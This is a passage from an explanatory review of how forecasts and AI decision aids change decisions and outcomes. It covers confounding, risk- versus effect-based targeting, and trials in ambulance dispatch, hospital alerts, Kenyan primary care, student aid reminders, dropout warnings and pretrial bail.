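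To produce such forecasts from ordinary records, developers must account for everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues give age as an example in lung cancer, because older patients are less likely to have surgery and also tend to die sooner. The numbers below are invented.

| Patients | Survival after surgery | Survival after radiotherapy |
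|---|---|---|
| Younger | 64 of 80 (80%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Older | 10 of 20 (50%) | 44 of 80 (55%) |
| All | 74 of 100 (74%) | 59 of 100 (59%) |

A model that ignored age would favour surgery for everyone, by 15 points. Within each age group the difference is only five points, and radiotherapy is better for older patients. If the hospital hadn't recorded age, the model's developers could not have corrected for it. They also need records of both treatments for every kind of patient. If no older patient had received surgery, the forecast for surgery in that group would be a guess. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) warns that evaluating new treatment policies on old records can fail catastrophically when models go beyond the cases those records cover.

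Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help, as Dominitz and Manski (2025) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. Suppose half of the patients with a disease received a drug, and 60% of them survived. If everyone had received it, overall survival could have been anywhere from 30% to 80%, because nobody knows how the other half would have responded. More records like these would not narrow that range. Narrowing it requires a different kind of data or an assumption about the missing outcomes, and stronger assumptions make the answer less credible. Dominitz and Manski see no sign that current AI systems will handle this problem better than people do.

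Randomised trials provide the best data because chance decides who gets which treatment. But most trials are too small to give reliable forecasts for many kinds of patients, and their strict entry rules exclude many of the people doctors treat. Developers therefore often rely on ordinary patient records and test how much their results would change if they had missed an important factor.

The estimated effect of an intervention can depend heavily on the method. *Making predictions under interventions* compares several approaches using the New Zealand data. For people who smoke, the median risk of cardiovascular disease was 3.9%, and three methods estimated that quitting would lower it to between 2.5% and 2.8%. For blood pressure drugs, the median risk was 3.9% without them. One method estimated the same risk with the drugs, and another estimated 4.5%. An increase would mean that the drugs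 do harm, which suggests that the second method had not fully corrected for the poorer health of the people who take them.

Repeated visits add another difficulty, because once a patient starts taking a blood pressure drug, their readings already reflect its effect. A model that uses the new reading and then subtracts the drug's benefit counts that benefit twice. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) avoids this by using an estimate of what the blood pressure would have been without the drug. In the records of 4 million British patients, this removed inconsistencies between visits without making the model worse at ranking patients by risk.

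### When a risk forecast is enough

Given these difficulties, a doctor might reasonably prefer an ordinary risk forecast. If a treatment lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion, the people at greatest risk gain the most. For example, a drug that cuts risk by a quarter lowers a 40% risk to 30%, but a 4% risk only to 3%. In that case, helping those with the worst predicted outcomes first (risk-based targeting) selects the same people as helping those expected to improve most (effect-based targeting). Public bodies face the same choice when they decide whom to help.

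Some trials support this argument. *Integrated care in patients with atrial fibrillation* analyses a trial of coordinated care for people with an irregular heartbeat. The care reduced the death rate by about the same proportion at every level of risk. It reduced deaths by 3.3 percentage points in the quarter of patients at lowest risk, a difference that could have been due to chance, and by 12 points in the quarter at highest risk.

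Patients at higher risk often benefit more from treatment, but not always. *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* reviews 65 reports that used models to look for differences in treatment effects within trials. In 24 of them, the differences were credible and large enough to matter to patients. Methods based on risk were more likely to find credible differences than methods that modelled the effects directly. But in two reports the treatment helped low-risk patients and may have harmed high-risk ones, and in two others patients at medium risk gained the most. Balcarcel and colleagues similarly argue that ECMO may be futile for a patient with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a transplant, yet help another patient whose risk of death is just as high.

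Risk-based targeting also requires an estimate of each patient's risk without the treatment, which is itself a forecast under intervention. The pneumonia model would have failed this requirement, since it rated asthma patients as low-risk only because they had received intensive care.

In the radiotherapy example, benefit does rise with risk. Without treatment, 80% of the patients with fast-growing tumours die, compared with 40% of the others, and the fast-growing group gains ten times as much from radiotherapy. If the centre had used its model to treat the patients with the worst forecasts, it would have chosen the right group. But the two forecasts, 40% and 62%, would have been the same if radiotherapy had helped only the slow-growing tumours. To know which group to treat, the centre also needed an estimate of survival without radiotherapy.

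## What have trials of clinical decision aids found?

A forecast can help a patient only if it gives clinicians information they didn't already have, they act differently because of it, and the new action works better than the old one. Staff also have to keep using the aid once it is no longer new. A randomised trial of an aid tests all of these conditions together, so a trial that finds no benefit may not show which one was not met.

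Some aids only forecast a risk, which can leave a doctor unsure what to do. Others recommend an action or comment on the doctor's plan, but their advice may be wrong for the patient, or the doctor may reject it.

### A better forecast and the same decisions

In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) asked 51 American oncologists about three invented patients with advanced lung cancer. For each patient, the doctors first estimated life expectancy. They also decided whether to refer the patient to palliative care, which aims to relieve symptoms and distress, and whether to begin advance care planning, a conversation about the treatment the patient would want later. They then saw the same case with an algorithm's forecast and answered again.

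The algorithm was imaginary, and the researchers based its forecasts on an established lung cancer index that they had updated with advice from specialists. They judged the doctors' estimates against the same index, counting an estimate as accurate if it was within a third of the index's figure. After doctors saw the forecast, the share of accurate estimates rose from 54.9% to 75.8%, a gain of 20.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, was 13.9 to 27.9 points.

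The doctors hardly changed their recommendations after seeing the forecasts. Beforehand, they recommended advance care planning in 81.7% of cases and palliative care in 69.9%. Afterwards, they changed two of their 153 answers on advance care planning (1.3%) and one of 153 on palliative care (0.7%).

The doctors did not necessarily ignore useful information. Guidelines recommend both steps for all three patients, whatever their prognosis, so a doctor who follows them had no reason to change course because of a more accurate forecast. For the patient with the worst outlook, 98% of the doctors had already recommended planning and 94% palliative care. Only 43% had recommended palliative care for the patient with the best outlook, but a forecast that she would live for about three years was unlikely to persuade the others.

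The study also gave the forecasts little chance to change a decision. Doctors answered the same questions twice in quick succession and may simply have stuck to their first answers. The study randomised only the format of the forecast (in months, as a comparison with the doctor's other patients, or both), so no separate group went without one. Parikh and colleagues report that results in real clinics have varied, and that some programmes that showed doctors mortality forecasts have increased planning conversations and palliative care.

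### Choosing who gets the ambulance

A forecast is more likely to change an action when someone has to choose immediately. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports MADLAD, a randomised trial at two Swedish emergency dispatch centres. It covered situations in which one ambulance was free and at least two low-priority patients were waiting for it. Dispatchers enrolled 1,845 of these situations, and the researchers analysed 1,245 after excluding those that broke the protocol or involved a patient who declined to take part.

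The model used the dispatch nurses' notes and the callers' answers to forecast four outcomes, such as an abnormal first examination by the ambulance crew or a hospital admission. It combined these forecasts into a risk score. In 660 situations the dispatcher's screen marked the patient with the highest score, and in the other 585 the computer stored the scores without showing them. The dispatcher then spoke to the nurses and made the final choice.

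The model was not especially accurate. Its C-index, which is the same as the AUC for yes/no outcomes, ranged from 0.583 to 0.746 across the outcomes it forecast. But the dispatchers found the task difficult. The researchers counted a choice as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest National Early Warning Score, or to one tied for the highest. This score adds up points for abnormal vital signs such as pulse and breathing rate.

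| Who chose the patient | Share of choices that were correct |
|---|---|
| Chance | 55.7% |
| Dispatchers without the model's advice | 62.5% |
| Dispatchers with the model's advice | 68.3% |
| The model alone (estimated) | 72.2% |

The advice multiplied the odds of a correct choice by 1.28, with a 95% interval from 1.00 to 1.63, where 1.00 means no effect. The researchers report that the result could be statistically significant or not depending on the random numbers they used to fill in some missing vital signs.

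In the trial, dispatchers chose the patient the model ranked first 54.0% of the time without seeing the scores and 80.9% of the time when the scores were on screen. The forecast therefore contained information that the staff lacked, and it changed what they did. With the scores, they also took a median of 96 seconds to send the ambulance instead of 202, although the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

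Dispatchers achieved about 60% of the improvement they would have made by always following the model. They lost the rest by overruling it in one case in five. The table implies that their choices in those cases were correct about 20 percentage points less often than the model's would have been. Some of these decisions may have been better than they look, because a nurse can hear things in a call that vital signs don't capture.

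The screen also showed the model's confidence, which should have helped dispatchers decide when to overrule it. The model was right 78.5% of the time when its confidence was high and 67.4% when it was low, but dispatchers followed it about equally often in both cases (81.7% and 80.3%).

Of the 350 comparisons excluded for breaking the protocol, 200 had first been assigned to the group without advice. Dispatchers may have repeated some comparisons in the hope of seeing the scores. This suggests that they valued the tool, but it is also a weakness of the trial. The patients in the two groups were similar, so it probably didn't distort the main result much.

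MADLAD measured how ill patients were when the ambulance crew examined them, so it cannot show whether any patient recovered better. Its targeting, like other risk-based targeting, was based on the untested assumption that the sickest patient gains most from being reached first.

An earlier randomised trial tested alerts for possible cardiac arrests during emergency calls and found no effect. Spangler and colleagues put this down to nurses not acting on the alerts.

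### Alerts for hospital patients who are getting worse

Early warning systems use a patient's hospital record to forecast whether the patient is about to become dangerously ill. Hospitals often pair the forecast with a set response, such as a visit from a rapid response team of critical care staff. This makes it harder for anyone to receive the forecast and do nothing.

The strongest evidence that such a system can save lives comes from a trial by Rossetti and colleagues (2024), *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*. The trial randomised 74 hospital units in two healthcare systems, with about 60,000 admissions. The system analysed nurses' records as they were entered. According to NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises medical research, 0.55% of patients died in hospital in the units with the system, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one death fewer for every 250 patients.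 Patients in the units with the system also had shorter stays, and their risk of death was about 36% lower after adjusting for differences between the groups.

NEJM Journal Watch adds that warning systems based on physiological measurements have had mixed results. Nursing records may work better because they reflect what nurses have noticed at the bedside. If so, the system may have helped partly by alerting doctors to what nurses already knew. The trial cannot confirm this, because comparing deaths between units measures only the combined effect of the forecast and the response.

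Another randomised trial had a less encouraging result. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* tested alerts that went directly to a rapid response team. The researchers had already shown that their method could predict transfers to intensive care and deaths. *Effects of a Rapid Response System Driven by Real-time Automated Clinical Alerts* reports that over six months the response did not reduce deaths, transfers to intensive care or the need for long-term care, but did shorten hospital stays. The forecasts were informative and reached people whose job was to act on them, so the most likely problem is the response itself. But a six-month study could also miss a modest reduction in deaths.

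Two non-randomised studies of the Epic Deterioration Index, a widely used commercial score, found benefits. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* covered four wards of one academic hospital, where a high score prompted nurses and doctors to review the patient together. The researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. These patients should be nearly alike apart from the alert, so this gives better evidence than simply comparing patients with and without alerts. The Hospitalist reports a fall of 10.4 percentage points in escalations of care, which include calls to the rapid response team, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests.

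That measure mixes what happened to patients with what staff chose to do. Staff who have already reviewed a patient may feel less need to call the rapid response team, so fewer calls would count as a success even if patients were just as ill.

The 2026 study linking automatic alerts to lower mortality used the same index differently. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that 11 New Jersey hospitals recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes and automatically alerted a rapid response team when it reached the highest-risk category. Among 23,132 high-risk patients, the share who died fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced the system. The share of high-risk stays with a call to the team rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care didn't increase significantly.

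This was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial. The raw figures imply a 24% drop in the odds of death, but the drop was 18% after the researchers adjusted for the patients' risk, so some of the improvement came from differences between the earlier and later patients. The hospitals had also been making other changes. AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%*, a 2024 item from an association of nurse leaders, mentions a sepsis alert and a new process for reviewing deaths.

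The researchers credit the whole programme, including staff training, and one senior author attributes the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm". This explanation is plausible because more patients were seen by a specialist team that could help them. But the study cannot show how many would have survived if the hospitals had trained their staff and expanded the team's work without the index.

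The two Epic studies also show why the response deserves as much attention as the score. In one, fewer calls to the rapid response team counted as part of the success, while the other relied on making more of them. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) tested six early warning scores on past admissions to seven hospitals. Hospitals can learn from such comparisons which score ranks patients best, but not which response to attach to it.

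### Advice on treatment plans in Kenya

Language models can comment on a clinician's whole plan instead of forecasting one risk. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested such an aid at 16 clinics run by Penda Health, a private provider in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine, provide most of the care there. The researchers randomly assigned 52 of them to the aid and 51 to the ordinary record system. They saw 9,691 patients who joined the trial between April and July 2025.

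The aid, AI Consult, used the model GPT-4o. It read the notes as the clinical officer typed them and showed a green, yellow or red signal with suggestions about diagnosis and treatment. Red meant a critical concern. The clinical officer could accept, change or ignore the advice.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the aid and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the aid. The 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit.

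The raw percentages and the adjusted result differ in direction because the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 585 patients saw a clinician without the aid and 90 saw one with it. At another, 24 saw a clinician without the aid and 329 saw one with it. Adjusting for this imbalance is sensible and was part of the main analysis, but an estimate that changes direction when adjusted is weak evidence of a benefit.

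The result is also only weak evidence that the aid doesn't work. The researchers planned a trial large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Their best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more.

Even a good aid would probably have a small effect, because some of the benefit is lost at each step between the advice and the patient's outcome. In a hypothetical example, treatment fails in 20 of every 1,000 patients without the aid. The aid has better advice than the clinician's own plan for 200 of the 1,000, clinicians follow it for 100 of those, and the new treatment prevents a failure in five. Failures would then fall from 20 to 15 per 1,000. A trial with the same statistical standards as the Kenyan trial would need more than 30,000 patients to detect that reduction.

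In the Kenyan study, a panel of doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in about 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their response justified in only 28.4%. Much of the advice was therefore sound but had a limited effect on what clinicians did.

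Other results suggest that the aid improved clinicians' notes more than the care they gave. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with the aid (95% interval 1.25 to 2.34), and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were also higher (95% interval 1.28 to 2.36 times as high). But the trial found no clear difference in whether patients with a fever received the right antibiotics, or in how clinicians diagnosed and treated high blood pressure. The record system let clinicians copy suggestions into their notes, which could have improved the written plan more than the patient's care.

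*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier and more positive study of almost the same tool at the same clinics, found that clinicians with access to it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. All the clinicians surveyed said the tool improved their care, and 75% called the effect substantial. These are good signs, but the later trial shows that they don't guarantee a measurable improvement in patients' health.

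Researchers can test whether a better-looking plan is actually better by having another doctor examine the same patient. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used this design at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers wrote a care plan and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Doctors at the clinic saw and treated the same patients, then assessed the plans without knowing which had been revised. Laboratory tests for common conditions also provided a check that didn't depend on anyone's notes.

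The Kenyan trial found a possible saving. Clinicians with the aid spent about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics, while the language model cost about 4 cents per patient. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and the 4 cents excludes the cost of building and maintaining the system. They found no sign that the aid caused serious harm, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

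### Which link failed?

The table sorts the studies by what each shows about the chain. "Not separated" means the study tested the whole system without measuring that link.

| Study | Randomised? | Did clinicians learn something new? | Did they act differently? | Did patients do better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parikh and colleagues, survival forecasts | Only the form of the forecast | Yes | Hardly at all | Not tested |
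| Spangler and colleagues, ambulance priority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| Rossetti and colleagues, alerts from nursing records | Yes, by hospital unit | Not separated | Not separated | Yes, fewer deaths |
| *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* | Yes | Not separated | Not separated | Shorter stays, but no fewer deaths |
| *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* | No | Not separated | Probably | Unclear |
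| Rutgers Health, automatic calls to a response team | No | Not separated | Yes | Fewer deaths, but the cause is uncertain |
| Agweyu and colleagues, advice on treatment plans | Yes, by clinician | Probably | Partly | No clear benefit |

MADLAD separates the first two links best, because the computer calculated risk scores for both groups but showed them in only one, so the researchers could see how often dispatchers would have made the model's choice anyway and whether that choice was better. The Kenyan trial switched the aid off completely in the comparison group. Its review of red alerts shows how clinicians responded to the advice, but not how often they would have made the same decision without it.

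Once a model is running, hiding its forecasts from a comparison group takes little extra work. If the Kenyan researchers had done this, they could have compared treatment failures in only the visits where the aid would have flagged a problem with the plan. An effect is easier to detect in those visits because it is not diluted by patients whose plans the aid would not have flagged.

We can't tell from these trials whether forecasting a risk works better than recommending an action, because none of them gave some clinicians a forecast and others a recommendation for the same decision. Behaviour changed most clearly when the forecast came with an obvious next step, such as sending an ambulance to a particular patient or calling the response team. The oncologists received only a number, but they also had less reason to change their decisions.

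There is even less evidence on whether staff keep using an aid. MADLAD ran for almost four years and found no clear decline in how often dispatchers followed the model. However, its best estimate was that the odds of their following it fell by about 2% a month, with an interval that only just included no change. If that decline is real, a rate of 81% would drop to about 77% after a year.

How an aid fits into the working day probably affects whether people keep using it. In the version of AI Consult described in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, clinicians had to press a button and choose one of four kinds of feedback, while the version in the trial ran automatically. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* also reports that its results depended on actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool. The Kenyan trial enrolled patients for less than three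 months, which is too short to show whether clinicians would still be reading the alerts a year later.

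## What happened when public bodies acted on forecasts?

Public bodies rarely have enough help for everyone who might need it, so many use forecasts to decide who gets it first. They usually choose risk-based targeting, because the people with the worst forecasts seem to need help most and a model can learn to forecast outcomes from existing records. Effect-based targeting is harder, because finding out who would gain most usually takes an experiment.

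### Reminding students to apply for aid

American students have to renew their applications for federal financial aid every year. The City University of New York (CUNY) and ideas42, a behavioural science organisation, tested whether extra emails and text messages would get more community college students to renew by the priority deadline of 30 June. None of the students had renewed by February. A control group got only the college's usual emails. The others also got messages that encouraged them to make a plan, or warned that college would probably cost them more if they didn't renew.

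Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2024) analysed the results in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*. In 2017, the experiment covered 25,167 students, and the messages raised the share who filed on time by 6.4 percentage points, from 37% to 43%. In 2018, it covered 40,638 students, and the messages raised the share by 12.1 points, from 38% to 50%.

The researchers then asked which students CUNY should have chosen if it could have sent messages to only half of them. To estimate how much the messages would help each student, they used a causal forest of 3,000 decision trees, each built from a different random sample of students. Each tree repeatedly splits the students by characteristics such as age, grades and credits earned, choosing splits that make the messages' effect differ as much as possible between groups. For a new student, the method finds the earlier students who most often ended up in the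 same group as that student, and compares the filing rates of those who got messages and those who didn't. Because the messages were assigned at random, the difference is an estimate of their effect.

Random assignment also let the researchers estimate a policy's results without running it. They looked at students the policy would have messaged who did get messages, and at students it would have skipped who got none. They tested each policy on students whose data had not been used to design it. The table shows the results for 2017 as a share of what CUNY would have gained by messaging everyone.

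| Which half of the students gets messages | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| Those least likely to file without messages | Less than a third |
| A random half | Half |
| Those with the largest effects according to the causal forest | 68% |
| Those with the largest effects according to a simpler model | About 75% |

Risk-based targeting would have done worse than choosing students at random, raising the overall filing rate from 36.5% to only about 38.5%. These figures imply that the messages raised filing by about 4 percentage points among the students least likely to file, and by 9 or 10 points among the others. Athey and colleagues suggest that a reminder works best on students who are already close to filing. Some of the students least likely to file had dropped out of college by the time the messages arrived, and the messages had less effect on them.

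The simpler model, which the researchers preferred, starts with a forecast of each student's chance of filing without messages. It then assumes that the messages multiply every student's odds of filing (the chance of filing divided by the chance of not filing) by the same amount. If the messages multiply the odds by 1.5, a 10% chance of filing rises to 14%, a 50% chance to 60%, and a 90% chance to 93%. The model therefore puts students with middling chances first. In the experiment, students with the lowest chances belonged at the end of the list.

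### Why a direct estimate of the effect can lose

The model built on forecasts of filing chose students better than the method designed to estimate effects because effects are much harder to estimate than outcomes. Researchers can see whether a student in the control group filed, but not whether the same student would have filed after receiving the messages. They have to estimate the effect by comparing groups, and each group's filing rate varies by chance.

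Suppose 400 similar students have a filing rate of about 40%, and half of them get messages. The typical chance error is about 3.5 points in the estimated filing rate without messages and 4.9 points in the estimated effect of the messages. An error of 3.5 points hardly matters when some students are tens of points more likely to file than others. But when the CUNY researchers split students into halves with larger and smaller estimated effects, the average effects differed by only three to five points, so errors of 4.9 points can easily put students in the wrong order by effect.

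The causal forest found real differences between students but exaggerated them. The simpler model avoids much of this noise because it estimates only one number for the effect of the messages and takes the differences between students from the forecast. In simulations based on the same students, the simpler model did well when effects varied only moderately, and the causal forest did best when they varied three times as much as it had estimated. Halving the number of students made the simpler model look even better.

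The simpler model could still fail if the help worked differently. Only the experiment showed that the students least likely to file did not gain the most. An official who had only the forecasts could reasonably have guessed that they would. CUNY had little reason to leave anyone out, because messages are cheap and the researchers found no sign that the messages discouraged students from filing. The order in which students get help matters more when the help is expensive, as with individual tutoring.

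### Do the people at greatest risk usually gain the most?

One experiment with reminders can't show how to target other kinds of help. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2025) used five randomised trials to compare the two approaches. The trials tested grants for very poor families in India, job training in the United States, small classes in Tennessee, acupuncture for headaches and a liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery.

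In most of the trials, people with worse predicted outcomes seemed to benefit more. The exception was job training, which had about the same effect at every level of risk. Risk-based targeting also tended to do modestly better than choosing people at random, but the uncertainty intervals overlapped in all five trials, so no single trial establishes the advantage.

Effect-based targeting did clearly better than risk-based targeting in only one of the five trials, the one on class sizes. To see what better estimates could achieve, Sharma and Wilder also ranked people using their actual outcomes in the trials. Effect-based targeting then did clearly better in all five. No public body could do this, because it has to choose whom to help before it knows the results. A person's outcome also depends partly on luck that no model could predict, so this test probably overstates what better data would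 achieve.

Some officials would rather help people at high risk even if others would gain more. Sharma and Wilder calculated how strong this preference must be to justify risk-based targeting. They first removed 5% or 10% of the data to bias the estimated effects, as ordinary records might. For the Tennessee classes, officials would have to value a gain for a child at the 75th percentile of risk roughly 4 to 12 times as much as the same gain for a child at the 25th percentile. For the Indian grants and the sore throats, officials would need no such preference, because risk-based targeting did at least as well without one.

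Sharma and Wilder conclude that too little data is a bigger obstacle than biased data. The artificial bias they added made little difference in trials where the model could hardly predict effects even without it. But real records can be biased in worse ways, as the pneumonia records were.

Companies face the same choice when they try to keep customers. Athey and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Ascarza in which a retention programme did considerably worse when it targeted the customers most likely to leave than when it targeted those it was estimated to influence most. They also cite a 2023 study by Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa that compares "high-risk" and "high-benefit" approaches to treating high blood pressure.

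In many medical trials, patients at higher risk do gain more from treatment. One possible reason for the difference is that a drug can work whatever the patient intends, while a reminder or a discount works only if it changes someone's mind. The people most likely to leave a company or fail to file may be the hardest to persuade.

### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

By 2015, more than half of American public schools had an early warning system for dropouts. Wisconsin introduced a statewide system in 2012 that used more than 40 pieces of information, including test scores, absences and family income, to forecast each student's chance of finishing high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system's forecasts for about 215,000 eighth-grade students.

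The system ranked students well, with an AUC of 0.80. It also gave each student a risk label.

| Risk label | Share of students | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|
| Low | About 83% | Nearly 97% |
| Moderate | About 6% | 83% |
| High | About 11% | Under 70% |

The predicted probabilities of graduating on time were too low, especially for White students. Among students whose actual chance was 80%, White students scored around 35% and non-White students close to 60%. Counsellors who started with the lowest scores would therefore have reached White students before non-White students at equal risk. This problem is not visible in the statewide AUC.

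About two thirds of school districts used the system regularly. Counsellors mainly used it to decide which new ninth-grade students to look at first. The state recommended that schools start with the high-risk group but didn't require it. A high-risk label could lead to counselling, tutoring or other help, depending on the school.

To test whether the labels helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared students just above and just below the cutoffs between labels, using the same regression discontinuity design as the hospital study of alerts. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, students got a high-risk label if their score plus its margin of error was below 78.5 out of 100.

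Labeling students high-risk instead of moderate-risk raised their chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% interval −2.0 to 11.6). Labeling students moderate-risk instead of low-risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect, but a large effect is also possible. A gain of 4.8 points is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The estimates apply only to students near the cutoffs between labels, so they provide little evidence about the students at greatest risk.

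Randomised trials of other early warning systems have also had disappointing results. Perdomo and colleagues describe one with 73 schools and about 38,000 students. After a year, slightly fewer students were chronically absent in the schools with a system, but the researchers found no effect on suspensions or low grades. Another trial, of 41 schools over two years, had similar results.

Perdomo and colleagues doubt that Wisconsin needed a forecast for each student. Five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. If a model already includes a student's school and district, adding the student's own test scores and absences improves its forecasts only slightly. The researchers calculate that the state could have raised graduation rates by at least as much by choosing students according to their schools and districts instead.

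This calculation assumes that help works equally well for every student who isn't already very likely to graduate. That may not be true, since reminders in the CUNY experiment helped some groups of students much more than others. Still, the calculation is a good reason not to pay for more accurate individual forecasts before finding out which kinds of help work.

In October 2023, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction told school districts that it was pausing the system while it looked for tools that met the current needs of staff and students. It advised schools to keep using local data to prevent dropouts.

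A data-driven advising programme at Georgia State University had a better result. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that the programme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial. The programme combined data with advice to students, so the result doesn't show how much the data alone contributed.

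### Risk scores for judges

After an arrest, an American judge often decides whether the person must pay cash bail to go free before trial. Many courts give judges the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to score people from 1 to 6 on their risk of missing a court date and their risk of committing a new crime. It also flags a raised risk of violent crime. Local rules then turn the scores into a recommendation.

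Dane County in Wisconsin tested the assessment in a randomised trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Court staff gave the judge the scores if the case number was even and withheld them if it was odd (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). The judge always had a police officer's account of the arrest, and sometimes also heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family or criminal history.

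*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results, in which the scores changed decisions modestly. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, judges released 45% on a signature bond (a promise to return to court that requires no payment) when they saw the scores and 58% when they did not.

But new criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the scores and 27% without them, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers also found no significant change in missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or racial disparities.

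Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations. One is that the scores were not very accurate, since people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. The other is that bail hardly affects behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of the people arrested would commit a new crime or miss court if released on a signature bond but not if they had to pay bail. For everyone else, the judge's choice would not change the result.

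If that estimate is right, even a perfect forecast could have prevented misconduct by only about five in every hundred people. The change in decisions during the trial would have prevented far less. For people with a score of 5, the scores reduced the use of signature bonds by 13 percentage points. If 5% of the people affected responded to bail, the misconduct rate would fall by 0.13 × 0.05, or about 0.65 percentage points. A trial would need a very large number of cases to detect a change that small.

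### What counts as a correct decision?

The judge in Dane County often disagreed with the assessment's recommendations. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data from 1,891 cases. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases where the judge had not seen it and about 76% of cases where the judge had.

The researchers counted a decision as correct if the judge required bail from someone who would otherwise have caused trouble, or released someone on a signature bond who then caused none. By this measure, the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate. Following them automatically would have led to more mistakes about missed court dates and violent crime. In particular, the assessment too often recommended bail for people who would have caused no trouble without it.

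The judge's disagreement therefore probably did no harm, whereas the Swedish dispatchers did worse when they overruled their model. But the measure has the same weakness as risk-based targeting, because it counts bail as correct for a high-risk person even if bail doesn't change what that person does.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by considering what each person would do under each decision. With two decisions and two outcomes, there are four types of people. The researchers chose the names for these types.

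| Type | Without cash bail | With cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new arrest | No new arrest |
| Preventable | New arrest | No new arrest |
| Backlash | No new arrest | New arrest |
| Hopeless | New arrest | New arrest |

Some defendants would be arrested again if released without bail, but not if bail were set. Others would be arrested again either way. A risk score that forecasts behaviour without bail cannot distinguish these two groups, although bail prevents a crime only in the first. For a third group, bail causes a crime.

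The difference can reverse a judge's priorities. Suppose a new arrest has a cost of 1 and bail has a cost of 0.2, to cover the harm of jailing people who can't pay. One defendant has a 50% chance of a new arrest without bail and a 48% chance with it. Bail raises the expected cost from 0.50 to 0.48 + 0.20 = 0.68. Another defendant has a 30% chance without bail and a 5% chance with it, so bail lowers the expected cost from 0.30 to 0.25. A risk score would put the first defendant ahead of the second, although bail is worthwhile only for the second. (These numbers are invented.)

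Imai and colleagues' method requires estimating what people would do under each decision, which means accounting for everything that influenced the judges. Their data come from a trial of the same assessment in Utah. Accounting for every influence is more plausible there than usual, because the judges decided from written files without a hearing and the researchers obtained those files.

The Utah trial also shows how much the effect of a recommendation can depend on local habits. When judges did not see the assessment, they required cash bail in 52.7% of all cases even though it would have recommended release without bail. When they saw it, they still overrode such a recommendation in 46.1% of all cases. In Dane County, most disagreements were cases where the assessment recommended bail and the judge decided against it. The two places used the same scores but had their own rules for turning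 them into recommendations.

Larger changes have happened elsewhere. Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention fell sharply in New Jersey after the state introduced algorithmic risk assessments in 2017, but they warn that it is hard to separate the effect of such tools from that of wider reforms to reduce the number of people in jail.

### Recommendations that caseworkers ignored

Austria developed a profiling tool that could help caseworkers in employment offices decide which job seekers should get places on employment programmes. Liu and colleagues note concerns that its forecasts were biased by gender and citizenship.

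In an earlier pilot study, Behncke and colleagues (2009, summarised by Liu and colleagues) went further and estimated which programme would help each job seeker most. They randomly chose which caseworkers could see the resulting recommendations, and those who could see them largely ignored them.

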